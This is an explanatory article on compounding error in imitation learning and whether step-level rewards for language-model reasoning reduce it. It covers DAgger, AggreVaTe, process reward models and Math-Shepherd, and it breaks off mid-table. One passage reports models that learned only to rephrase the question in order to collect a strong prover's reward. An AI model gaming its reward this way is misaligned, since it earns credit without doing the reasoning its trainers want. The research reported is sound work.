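# Step-level reward and the compounding error problem from imitation learning

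## What compounding error and step-level reward are

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task by copying recordings of an expert doing it. A well-known difficulty is compounding error: a program that copies the expert well at any single step can still do badly over a long task, because its early mistakes lead it into situations that the recordings do not contain. Large language models may have the same difficulty, since they learn to reason partly by imitating worked solutions and each step they write builds on the text before it. Step-level reward is a training signal that scores each step of the reasoning, while an outcome reward scores only the result, usually by checking the final answer.

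### One slip in a five-step problem

A school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils and hands out 50 of them. It then receives 30 more and divides all its remaining pencils equally among 4 classrooms. Each classroom loses 7. How many pencils does each classroom have left? A correct solution takes five lines: 6 × 24 = 144, 144 − 50 = 94, 94 + 30 = 124, 124 ÷ 4 = 31, and 31 − 7 = 24.

Suppose a language model gets the first two lines right and then writes 94 + 30 = 114. If it makes no further mistakes, it goes on to 114 ÷ 4 = 28.5 and 28.5 − 7 = 21.5. The answer is wrong, even though the arithmetic in the last two lines is correct. The mistake also leaves the model with little to imitate at line 5, because worked solutions to problems about pencils rarely contain half pencils. It may well round the number or lose track of the problem.

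In imitation learning, the state is all the information the learner has when it chooses what to do next, and the action is what it does. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each state. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in the task, which is five in this story. The trace is the full sequence of steps.

A chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, fits these terms. If x is the problem and a₁, a₂ and so on are the lines of the solution, the state before line h is the text so far, (x, a₁, …, aₕ₋₁). The action is the next line, aₕ, and adding it to the text gives the new state. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, call this the autoregressive Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step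 choice, and "autoregressive" means that each output depends on the outputs before it.

Text differs from most of the tasks imitation learning was developed for, because a mistake stays in the state. A driver who drifts towards the kerb can steer back to roughly where the car would have been anyway, but a model that has written 114 can only add a correction after the wrong line. Researchers also have to choose what counts as one action. Rohatgi and colleagues use each token (a word or part of a word), while Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, use each line of reasoning. The pencil solution has a horizon of 5 when counted in lines and perhaps 60 when counted in tokens, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per line or per token.

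Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from an expert. From the recorded solutions, the learner picks the policy π that gives the expert's actions the highest probability in the expert's states. It does this by maximising the sum of log π(aₕ | x, a₁, …, aₕ₋₁) over every step of every solution. For language models, this is supervised fine-tuning. For example, Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021).

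During this training, the text before each line is always the human's, but once the model works alone, it continues from its own text. This mismatch between the states in training and the states the model reaches alone is called distribution shift. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe how small early departures from the expert can lead a learner into states where it imitates less accurately. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that operate web pages, where the training data contains the teacher's states but the student encounters its own at deployment. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that the models of 2021 had "no mechanism to correct their own errors".

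### Three meanings of "errors compound"

The phrase covers three different claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

**Independent slips.** Suppose that every step fails with the same probability ε, whatever has happened before. The chance of getting through H steps without a slip is then (1−ε)^H. At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes 5 steps cleanly about 95% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. It almost never completes 1,000. Setting the formula equal to one half gives the horizon at which the model succeeds half the time:

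H = ln 0.5 / ln(1−ε)

That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. For small ε, the expression is close to 0.69/ε, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the manageable task about ten times longer.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this result by assuming that step accuracy is constant and independent of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects itself. They credit similar assumptions to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". They draw a more hopeful conclusion from the formula, which is that once accuracy is high, a gain too small to notice on a short test can greatly extend the length of task a model can finish.

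The assumptions are easy to doubt. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, point to studies in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, while the others become easier to predict as text accumulates. They therefore use two error rates, one for the k tokens that matter and one for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1−e_key)^k · (1−e_non)^(H−k)

If an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which 50 are key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the error rate on the rest is negligible, the chance of an error-free answer is about 61%. If the 1% rate applied to all 1,000 tokens, the chance would be about 0.004%. Arbuzov and colleagues also argue that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the length of the text, which would further slow the fall in this chance as answers get longer.

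With a constant error rate ε per step, early errors do not make later ones more likely, and the expected number of errors over H steps is εH. The probability of success falls steeply with H because success requires every step to be correct.

In imitation learning, compounding error usually means that a mistake leads the learner into **unfamiliar states**, where it makes more mistakes. Behaviour cloning may bring the error rate down to ε on the expert's states, but this doesn't guarantee a low error rate on the states that follow a mistake, such as the one with 28.5 pencils. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a bound from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), under which expected mistakes can reach εH² instead of εH. It proposes DAgger, in which the expert labels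 the states that the learner itself reaches. Language model researchers call the same problem exposure bias or error amplification.

A model may also make more mistakes because the text it is continuing already contains some. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models the failure probability at each step as a base rate q plus a coefficient c times the sum of all earlier failure probabilities. This gives roughly q(1+c)^(h−1) at step h. If q is 1% and c is 0.05, values chosen here only for illustration, the failure rate is about 2.5% at step 20 and 11% at step 50. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not estimate c from data.

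Errors tend to cluster. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), they were 2.87 times as likely after a faulty step as after a correct one. This does not show that one error causes the next, because a hard problem can produce several errors in a row even if none of them influences the next. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues edited a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on a later turn. They call the effect of earlier errors on later accuracy self-conditioning. They suggest it occurs because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of error-filled working may be more errors.

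Under that explanation, the state need not be unfamiliar. Plenty of human writing contains bad arithmetic, and a model that follows errors with more errors is imitating that writing accurately. The two effects will often occur together, but they suggest different remedies. Expert labels on the model's own states address gaps in the training data. Removing old errors from the context, or training that rewards success rather than likely continuation, might reduce self-conditioning.

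### Rewarding the answer and rewarding the steps

Suppose a trainer grades the spoiled pencil solution with an outcome reward. The trainer compares 21.5 with 24 and gives the whole trace a 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) notes that the usual training methods then spread that single result evenly over every token, so lines 1 and 2 get the same blame as line 3. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve the credit or blame for a result, and an outcome reward helps little with it.

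A reward based only on the final answer can also reward bad reasoning. If the model had followed 94 + 30 = 114 with 114 ÷ 4 = 31, it would have reached the right answer through two false steps and received full reward. Uesato and colleagues therefore report trace error, the share of correctly answered problems with at least one wrong step, separately from final-answer error.

A step-level reward scores each line separately. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) distinguish process supervision, where the training data include a reward for every step, from outcome supervision, where they include only the total reward for the trace. This distinction doesn't specify what a step's score should measure, and more than one measure would be reasonable for the pencil problem.

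| Line | Text | Outcome reward | All lines so far correct? | Line correct, given the one before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 24 = 144 | none yet | yes | yes |
| 2 | 144 − 50 = 94 | none yet | yes | yes |
| 3 | 94 + 30 = 114 | none yet | no | no |
| 4 | 114 ÷ 4 = 28.5 | none yet | no | yes |
| 5 | 28.5 − 7 = 21.5 | 0 | no | yes |

Uesato and colleagues trained on labels like those in the fourth column. Annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, and every line from there on counted as incorrect. Sinha and colleagues measure step accuracy as in the last column, where a line counts as correct if it properly updates the previous line, even if the previous line was wrong. When every line after a mistake counts as incorrect, a sensible continuation gets the same label as a careless one, which limits what a model can learn about continuing after a mistake.

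A step score can also measure progress towards the right answer. The value of a state is the expected final reward when a given policy continues from there, and the advantage of an action is how much it changes that value. Suppose the model reaches the right answer 90% of the time after line 2, but only 10% of the time after writing 114 in line 3, since it only occasionally corrects the mistake. The value falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the advantage of line 3 is −0.8. These figures depend on the policy as well as the line, so the same mistake would reduce the value less for a model that corrected its mistakes more often.

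People cannot grade every step that a model writes in training, so trainers use a process reward model (PRM), a second model that scores reasoning steps. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs on 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. In one common form, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the PRM estimates the probability that a step is correct. The reward is the logarithm of that estimate, so errors in the estimate carry over to the reward. A step rated 98% likely to be correct gets a reward of -0.02, and a step rated 10% likely gets -2.3.

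During generation, a PRM's scores can be used to choose among candidate solutions or candidate next lines, which may keep a bad line out of the final answer but leaves the policy unchanged. Training on the scores changes the policy, so it should write fewer bad lines even when no scorer is present. Uesato and colleagues did both. For generation, they sampled 96 solutions per problem and used a reward model to pick one. For training, they sampled 96 candidates for each line, kept the best, and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting traces.

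Reports do not always distinguish between using step-level reward to train a policy and using it to choose among finished solutions. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes a model trained by rewarding each correct step, but it compares reward models by how well they pick the best of many finished solutions. That comparison does not show whether a policy trained on step scores would recover better from its own mistakes.

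### The question and three views of it

DAgger and step-level reward can both give feedback on-policy, that is, on traces that the learner itself produced, including those that have already gone wrong. They differ in what the feedback contains. An expert who saw 94 + 30 = 114 would show the model what to write next, whereas a PRM would give the line a low score and leave the model to find something better. The question is whether, despite this difference, rewarding each reasoning step reduces compounding error in language models as the expert's labels did in imitation learners.

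One view is that step-level reward, or dense feedback of some kind, can address compounding error. Agrawal and colleagues build directly on DAgger, using a better-informed version of the model to guide the current model at each state it reaches. A second view is that rewarding the final answer is enough. Jia and colleagues prove that, when the data cover the relevant states and actions well, learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the horizon H. A third view is that error accumulation is not what holds imitation back. Foster and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid any penalty for a longer horizon, provided that the learner's class of models contains the expert, total reward stays within a fixed range and the class is not too complex.

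## How interactive imitation learning reduced compounding error

All three views respond to theory that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed between 2010 and 2014, mostly with driving and video games in mind. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) traces the subject back to Dean Pomerleau, who in 1989 trained a small neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images by copying a human driver. Bagnell's simpler example is a racing game in which a linear model learns to turn screen images into steering angles but soon drives off the road. The cause is distribution shift, which begins as soon as a small steering error takes the car away from the middle of the road. The model is not too crude for the task and has not overfitted, because it does almost as well on recordings held back from training. A much larger set of recordings does not solve the problem.

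### The quadratic bound

The theory uses costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π over H steps. Suppose, for simplicity, that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε be the probability that the learner takes a different action, averaged over the states that the expert visits. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved that

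J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + εH²

The argument follows a run up to the learner's first departure from the expert. Until then, the learner is in states that the expert would also have reached. Its chance of first departing at step h is therefore at most εₕ, its error rate at that step on the expert's states. After the departure, ε gives no information about what the learner does, because ε covers only the expert's states. At worst, the learner pays 1 at step h and 1 at each of the H − h steps that follow. Adding up the possible first departures gives

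extra cost ≤ Hε₁ + (H−1)ε₂ + … + ε_H ≤ H(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H) = εH²

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, sketch the same sum and note that the extra cost cannot exceed H, so the full bound is the smaller of H and εH². When the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is εH(H+1)/2, about half of εH². Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, get εH(H−1)/2 because they count only the steps after the mistake.

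Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step of a 100-step task. If a mistake ruins that step and every later one, the expected number of ruined steps is the sum of 1 − 0.999^h for h from 1 to 100, which is about 4.9. About 90% of runs contain no mistake, and the others have about 51 ruined steps on average. If a mistake ruins only the step on which it happens, the expected number is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the expected number to about 18.8 in the first case and only 0.2 in the second.

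### Tasks that reach the bound

A toy example shows how a cloned driver can do this badly. The car starts on a road, where driving straight has a cost of 0, and swerving has a cost of 1 and puts the car on the verge. On the verge, steering back to the road has a cost of 0, while driving straight has a cost of 1 and keeps the car there. The expert never swerves, so the recordings contain no examples of driving on the verge, and the cloned driver may have learned to drive straight there too. If so, and if it swerves on average once in a thousand steps on the road, its expected cost over 100 steps is the 4.9 calculated above, against 0 for the expert.

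If the verge is replaced with a ditch that costs 1 per step and that the car can't be steered out of, the cloned driver's expected cost stays the same. But an expert's advice, which is useful on the verge, is useless in the ditch. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar pair of tasks, called LOOP and CLIFF.

An example closer to text comes from Kääriäinen (2006), whom Ross and colleagues cite. A program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has only its own previous output to go on. If its error rate in training is ε, the expected number of mistakes in use can reach

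H/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

This result applies when each item is a 0 or a 1 and a slip flips it, making every later item wrong until a second slip reverses the error. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes. For small ε, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to εH².

The example in the 2010 paper shows that a policy with error rate ε can do very badly. Rajaraman and colleagues object that behaviour cloning would not produce that policy, because on that example it matches the expert exactly after one recorded run. They instead analyse errors that come from having too few recordings. In a task with |S| states, H steps and N recorded runs, a cloned learner can copy the expert wherever a recording exists, and its average error rate is at most of order |S|/N. Substituting this for ε shows that its performance falls short of the expert's by at most order |S|H²/N.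 They also construct tasks on which no learner can do better, apart from a constant factor, so the quadratic growth in H is real in the worst case.

### DAgger

The first remedy let the learner influence which states the expert labels. Forward training, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2010, trains a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns to copy the expert's first action. The trainer then runs that policy for one step, asks the expert what to do next, and trains the second policy on the answers. Each policy therefore learns from the kind of state it will face in use, including states that follow earlier policies' mistakes. However, a task of 1,000 steps requires training 1,000 policies in sequence.

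DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, does the same job with a single policy. Ross and colleagues repeat four operations in each round i:

1. Run the task with the mixed policy πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1−βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each step the expert, π*, acts with probability βᵢ and the learner's current policy, π̂ᵢ, acts otherwise.
2. Ask the expert what it would do in every state the run reached. These answers are labels only, and the run does not follow them.
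3. Add the labelled states to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, to predict the expert's action on the whole collection.

After N rounds, the trainer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

The mixing parameter βᵢ usually starts at 1, which makes the first round ordinary behaviour cloning, and in the simplest version it drops to 0 from the second round on. A slower decline can help when early policies are so poor that they keep visiting the same useless states. In Super Mario Bros. experiments, Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 per stage when β was halved each round, against 2,980 with the simplest version, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Multiplying β by 0.9 each round slowed learning considerably.

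Ordinary learning theory assumes a fixed source of examples, but here the examples change whenever the policy does. Ross and colleagues turn to online learning, a theory in which a learner commits to a policy in each round and only then sees the loss for that round. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the rate at which policy π disagrees with the expert on the states from round i. An online algorithm has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight:

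(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N, where ε_N = min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π) and γ_N → 0

DAgger's rule of choosing the policy that does best on all the data so far has this property when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. In practice, the trainer minimises such a loss in place of the disagreement rate. Intuitively, according to Duisterhof and colleagues, the policy eventually stabilises because each new batch is a smaller share of the data than the last.

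If the average loss over the rounds is at most ε_N + γ_N, at least one policy has a loss no higher than that. Once βᵢ is 0, each policy's loss is measured on the states that policy itself reached. DAgger therefore finds a policy with a low error rate on its own states, provided that some policy in the learner's class fits the collected labels well. While the expert still takes some of the actions, the states differ somewhat from those the learner would reach alone. Ross and colleagues show that the two distributions differ by at most 2Hβᵢ, so β has to fall towards zero.

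This guarantee does not strictly cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Bagnell says the formal results hold for simpler learners, such as linear predictors, but calls the method "remarkably effective" with other learners too. A controller trained with it flew a small aircraft between trees nearly as well as a human pilot, and researchers have since applied the method to language-model agents.

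In the original experiments, the benefit depended on how much the learner's actions changed what it saw next. Ross and colleagues first used a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, so a steering error can send the kart over the edge. More laps from the human expert did not improve the cloned driver because the laps were nearly identical. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds its driver never fell off. In the Mario game, the expert was a planning program that jumped well before each obstacle, so the cloned player never saw how to get away from one. It often ended up stuck against an obstacle. DAgger's player encountered those positions in training and learned to escape.

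The third experiment, on handwriting, is closer to language modelling. A classifier read words letter by letter, using the image of each letter and its own guess at the previous one. It got 82% of characters right with no information about the previous letter, 83.6% after training with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is small, and only a small part of the input depended on earlier guesses. A language model writing a long solution has no new image at each step to help correct its mistakes, so the handwriting result is a poor guide to how much DAgger would help it.

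### Recoverability and the linear bound

A low error rate on the learner's own states does not by itself guarantee a low cost, because one error may be very expensive. Recoverability, μ, limits that expense. Let Q*ₕ(s, a) be the expected cost from step h onwards if the learner takes action a in state s and the expert then takes over. The task has recoverability μ if, for every step, state and action,

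Q*ₕ(s, a) − Q*ₕ(s, π*(s)) ≤ μ

Duisterhof and colleagues compare walking across a flat field with walking along a narrow mountain ridge. A walker may misstep equally often in both places, but μ is small in the field and very large on the ridge.

To derive DAgger's bound, let Jₕ be the expected cost when the learner acts for the first h steps and the expert finishes the task. J₀ is then the expert's cost, and J_H is the learner's. Moving from Jₕ₋₁ to Jₕ changes only who acts at step h. If the two would act alike, nothing changes, and if they differ, the cost rises by at most μ. So Jₕ − Jₕ₋₁ is at most μ times the learner's error rate at step h, on the states it reaches itself. Adding up all H differences gives

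J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + μHε

Here ε is the average error rate on the learner's states. For DAgger, Ross and colleagues prove a bound of μHε_N plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH.

On the toy road with a verge, an expert who takes over after a swerve steers straight back, so μ is 1. With H = 100 and an error rate of ε = 0.001, DAgger's bound is 0.1, ignoring the constant, while cloning's is εH² = 10. On the road with a ditch, a swerve at the first step costs 100 no matter who drives afterwards, so μ is 100 and both bounds are 10.

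The bounds for cloning and DAgger both use ε, but for different error rates. Cloning's ε is the error rate on the expert's states, which may be easy to learn, while DAgger's also covers the unusual states that the learner reaches. As Bagnell puts it, either the learning problem becomes too hard for the learner's class of policies, or one of the policies does well over the whole task. Comparing the two methods with an ε of 0.001 for both assumes that the extra states are no harder to learn.

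Without recoverability, access to the expert may not help at all. Rajaraman and colleagues constructed worst-case tasks that defeat even a learner that can query the expert during its own runs. After N runs, there are still states the learner has not seen, and when it reaches one, it is unlikely to recover for the rest of the task. They stress that DAgger may do better on tasks with more structure. They also show that error can grow more slowly with task length without a recoverability condition, if the expert is deterministic and the learner is given exactly how actions change the state. Under these conditions, their algorithm MIMIC-MD falls short of the expert by at most order |S|H^1.5/N. Language models meet the second condition, since each step only adds text, but there are so many possible texts that a bound proportional to |S| has little practical use.

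Swamy and colleagues prove that the quadratic growth can affect any learner that matches the expert only on recorded states. Even with a small matching error ε, such a learner can fall short of the expert's total reward by order εH². Learners that can ask the expert what to do in states they reach themselves have a bound of μHε. Another method runs the learner and compares the rewards its whole runs could earn with those the expert's runs could earn. Its bound is of order εH even when the learner cannot recover from a mistake, and it does not need to question the expert, but its ε is harder to make small. If a car swerves into a ditch, every step it spends there counts towards this ε, whereas cloning's ε counts only the swerve.

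### AggreVaTe: the expert's future cost as the label

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, show how this can fail with the example of a learner driving near a cliff. Once the learner goes over the edge, the expert's advice is always to keep going straight, which is easy to copy. A learner that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore have a low average error rate.

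AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) trains on the expert's future cost instead of the expert's action. The learner controls each run up to a randomly chosen step and tries some action there. The expert then finishes the run, and the trainer records the cost of the rest of the run, called the cost-to-go. Each training example consists of the state, the time, the action and the cost-to-go. As in DAgger, the trainer pools examples from all rounds. The next policy learns from them to choose actions with a low cost-to-go.

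*On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022) writes both kinds of label as a list of costs with one entry per action. A DAgger label assigns a cost of 0 to the expert's action and μ to every other action, while an AggreVaTe label estimates the actual cost of each action. In both proofs, the learner's extra cost is the sum of the differences Q*ₕ(s, a) − Q*ₕ(s, π*(s)) over its own states. AggreVaTe trains on estimates of Q* directly, so its proof doesn't need to replace each difference with μ. As the number of rounds grows, the bound approaches H times ε_class, where ε_class is the average future cost that the best policy in the class adds by not always choosing the lowest-cost action.

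AggreVaTe does not make a fatal mistake less harmful, since such a mistake still has a large cost-to-go. It helps when the learner cannot copy the expert everywhere and has to make some mistakes, because it favours mistakes that are easy to correct.

However, Ross and Bagnell point out that AggreVaTe may need a whole run to collect one label, while DAgger can collect one at each of the H steps of a run. They suggest training with DAgger first and refining the result with AggreVaTe.

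AggreVaTe can also mislead the learner when the expert is too good. Suppose there is a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so its cost-to-go is lower there. AggreVaTe may then send the learner down the short road even if no policy in the learner's class can stay on it and the learner could have managed the safe one. Similarly, in the pencil problem, an expert who took over after 94 + 30 = 114 could write a correction and still reach 24. The expert's cost-to-go would then barely rise after the mistake, although a model that rarely corrects itself would almost always go on to a wrong answer.

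The 2014 paper also describes No-Regret Policy Iteration, a form of reinforcement learning that reverses the roles. The starting states can come from the expert, and the learner finishes each run, so the cost-to-go is the learner's own. The guarantee is weaker, with a penalty of up to order H² times the mismatch between the starting states and those that a good policy would visit. Ross and Bagnell note that the guarantee means little unless the mismatch is very small.

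### Tasks graded only at the end

So far each step has had its own cost, and a run could cost as much as H. With an outcome reward, the whole run costs 0 or 1, which changes the bound for cloning. A learner with error rate ε on the expert's states departs from the expert in at most a fraction Hε of its runs and matches the expert in the rest. A run with a departure costs at most 1 more than the expert's would, so the extra cost is at most Hε, with no quadratic term.

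More generally, if R is the maximum total penalty for a run, the bound is RHε for cloning and μHε for DAgger. The following table shows both bounds for 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, leaving out DAgger's added constant.

| Task | R | μ | Cloning's bound | DAgger's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at each step, expert can repair a slip at once (verge) | 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Cost at each step, one slip is fatal (ditch) | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
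| Cost of 0 or 1 at the end, one slip is fatal | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

DAgger's improvement from H² to H appears only in the first row. It requires costs that add up step by step and mistakes that the expert could recover from. If a solution earns credit only for its final answer and one slip always spoils that answer, asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches does not improve the bound. Long tasks are still hard in this case because the chance of a slip grows with H, but independent slips would produce the same growth. Foster and colleagues' result on the logarithmic loss is separate and has its own conditions.

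Expert labels can still help on a task with a single final grade if mistakes can be corrected. μ can still be 1, because it is a maximum over all steps and a mistake in the last line may leave no room for a correction. But the proof adds up the steps one at a time, and a mistake that the expert could correct adds nothing to the sum. If only mistakes in the last 5 of 100 steps were uncorrectable, a learner with an error rate of 0.001 per step on its own states would fail at most 0.5 percentage points more often than the expert. A cloned learner with the same error rate that never corrected itself would fail in about 9.5% of runs. This improvement depends on the learner learning the expert's corrections.

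A task's row can also depend on how the trainer counts wrong lines. Suppose a solution's error is its number of wrong lines. Under the labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues, lines 3 to 5 of the spoiled pencil solution all count as wrong, so its error is 3. An expert who took over at line 4 could not lower that number, so the task belongs in the second row. If the trainer judges each line only against the one before, the error is 1 and the task belongs in the first row. When only the final answer matters to the user, the task belongs in the third row however the trainer scores the lines, unless the model can correct its mistakes.

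## The view that a step-level reward does the work of the expert in DAgger

DAgger avoids the quadratic bound because the expert judges the learner in the states the learner reaches. In the proof, this judgement matters only as a measure of the loss from each action, so a score that measured that loss, such as a step-level reward, should work as well as a recommended action. On this view, accurate step-level rewards protect a model from compounding error as DAgger does, without anyone having to write corrections.

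### The performance difference lemma

The argument rests on an identity that compares any two policies. Language-model papers work with rewards, so from here on higher is better. Let Vᴱ(s) be the value of state s if the expert takes over there, and Qᴱ(s, a) the value if the learner takes action a first. The expert's advantage for that action is Aᴱ(s, a) = Qᴱ(s, a) − Vᴱ(s). The performance difference lemma, which Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, credit to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002), is

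J(learner) − J(expert) = E[ Aᴱ(s₁, a₁) + Aᴱ(s₂, a₂) + … + Aᴱ(s_H, a_H) ]

The average is over the learner's own runs, so both the states and the actions are the learner's. DAgger's μHε bound comes from the same sum, with the actual loss at each disagreement replaced by its worst case, μ.

The proof is short for text because adding a given line always leads to the same new state and only the final answer earns a reward. The advantage of a line is therefore the expert's value after it minus the expert's value before it. Summing these differences over a trace cancels the intermediate values and leaves the final reward minus the expert's value at the start. The average of this quantity over the learner's traces is the gap between learner and expert.

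Suppose an expert who took over the pencil problem at the start, or after line 1 or 2, would reach 24 in 95% of attempts. The expert's success rate falls to 40% after line 3 (94 + 30 = 114), 10% after line 4 (28.5), and zero after line 5 (21.5). The advantages of the five lines are then 0, 0, −0.55, −0.30 and −0.10. Their sum, −0.95, is the trace's reward of 0 minus the expert's 0.95. An outcome reward gives only the total, while the advantages show that more than half of the loss came at line 3.

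Suppose a scorer estimates each advantage to within ε in the states the learner reaches. Its total over H steps is then off by at most Hε. If the learner's average total score is at least −δ, its success rate is at most δ + Hε below the expert's. The bound has no H² term because ε limits the scorer's error on the learner's states, not the expert's.

The guarantee is only useful if ε is small compared with 1/H. With 5 lines and an ε of 0.02, the total is off by at most 0.1. With 1,000 tokens and the same ε, the bound is 20, which is useless when the total reward for a run is at most 1. Random errors would largely cancel over a long trace, but a steady bias, such as scoring longer lines too high, would add up. The scorer also has to stay accurate as training changes the states the learner reaches.

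The lemma holds for any two policies, so an earlier version of the learner can replace the expert. The sum is then the improvement from one version to the next. *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), which treats each reasoning step as one action, uses the lemma as its main analytical tool.

Puzzles with an exact solver come closest to the ideal. In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour. Their solver computes N(s), the least work needed to win from state s, and the reward for each move is the drop in N it causes. In Sokoban, a move on a shortest solution scores 1, a wasted move scores 0 or less, and a move that makes the puzzle unsolvable scores minus the number of steps that were left to win. They compressed the extreme scores, then added the step scores to the outcome reward. The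 model did better on all three games than models trained on the outcome alone, including at difficulty levels that were not in its training data. Mathematics has no such solver, so trainers have to estimate how much a step helped.

### Labels from people and from continuations

Human annotators who mark the first mistake in a solution are in effect reporting the advantage under an imaginary expert that always succeeds from correct working and never recovers from an error. The value under this expert is 1 until the first mistake and 0 afterwards, so the mistake has an advantage of −1 and every other step has an advantage of 0. This is a coherent choice of expert for the lemma, though a pessimistic one.

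Human labels are expensive, especially for hard mathematics. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with an automatic procedure. A second model, the completer, writes eight continuations from the end of each step. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does. The team labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to problems from MATH, a harder set drawn from competitions, and trained a PRM on the hard labels.

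The hard label counts a step as good if any attempt succeeds, so it can count faulty steps as good. If the completer recovers from a faulty step only 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The soft label avoids this bias but is noisy. When the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of about 0.18. Reducing that to 0.02 would take 625 continuations per step, although a PRM trained on many noisy labels can average out some of the noise.

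Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) say in *RREDCoT* that sampling takes too much compute to be practical for long traces. They instead measure the probability the model assigns to a reference solution and answer after each segment of its reasoning. This requires no extra generation, but it undervalues a segment that leads towards a valid solution unlike the reference.

In *Math-Shepherd*'s reinforcement learning experiments, the PRM scored each step of the model's own traces. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% with a learned outcome reward. On MATH, it rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% with the outcome reward. For LLaMA2-7B, step scores beat the outcome reward by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 0.8 points on MATH. Step scores gave higher accuracy in all four comparisons, but the outcome reward alone produced more than half of each improvement.

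### Progress under a separate prover

A continuation-based score depends on who writes the continuations. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, call this policy the prover, μ, and reward each step by its advantage under the prover, Aᵘ, which is the change in the prover's chance of success. In training, they combine it with the learner's own value, Qᵖ, to give step h a weight of

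Qᵖ(sₕ, aₕ) + α Aᵘ(sₕ, aₕ)

where α sets the strength of the prover's influence.

The learner might seem the natural prover, but its own advantages add nothing to the average update. Reinforcement learning on the outcome reward already favours each step, on average, in proportion to how much it raises the learner's own chance of success. Adding the same quantity again only makes the update larger. (A precise estimate could still make individual updates less noisy.)

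A very strong prover is no better, because it can succeed after almost any step. If the learner merely restates the question, the prover still solves the problem, so the useless step isn't penalized. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success, instead of the change in it, they got models that only rephrased the question. AggreVaTe has the same problem when the expert drives a short road between two cliffs so well that its results don't reflect the danger to the learner.

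Best-of-K provers, which make K attempts and keep the best, show why a moderate prover works. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the selection is perfect, K attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1−p)^K. Take two candidate steps, one leaving the learner a 10% chance of success and the other a 30% chance:

| Prover | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Difference |
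|---|---|---|---|
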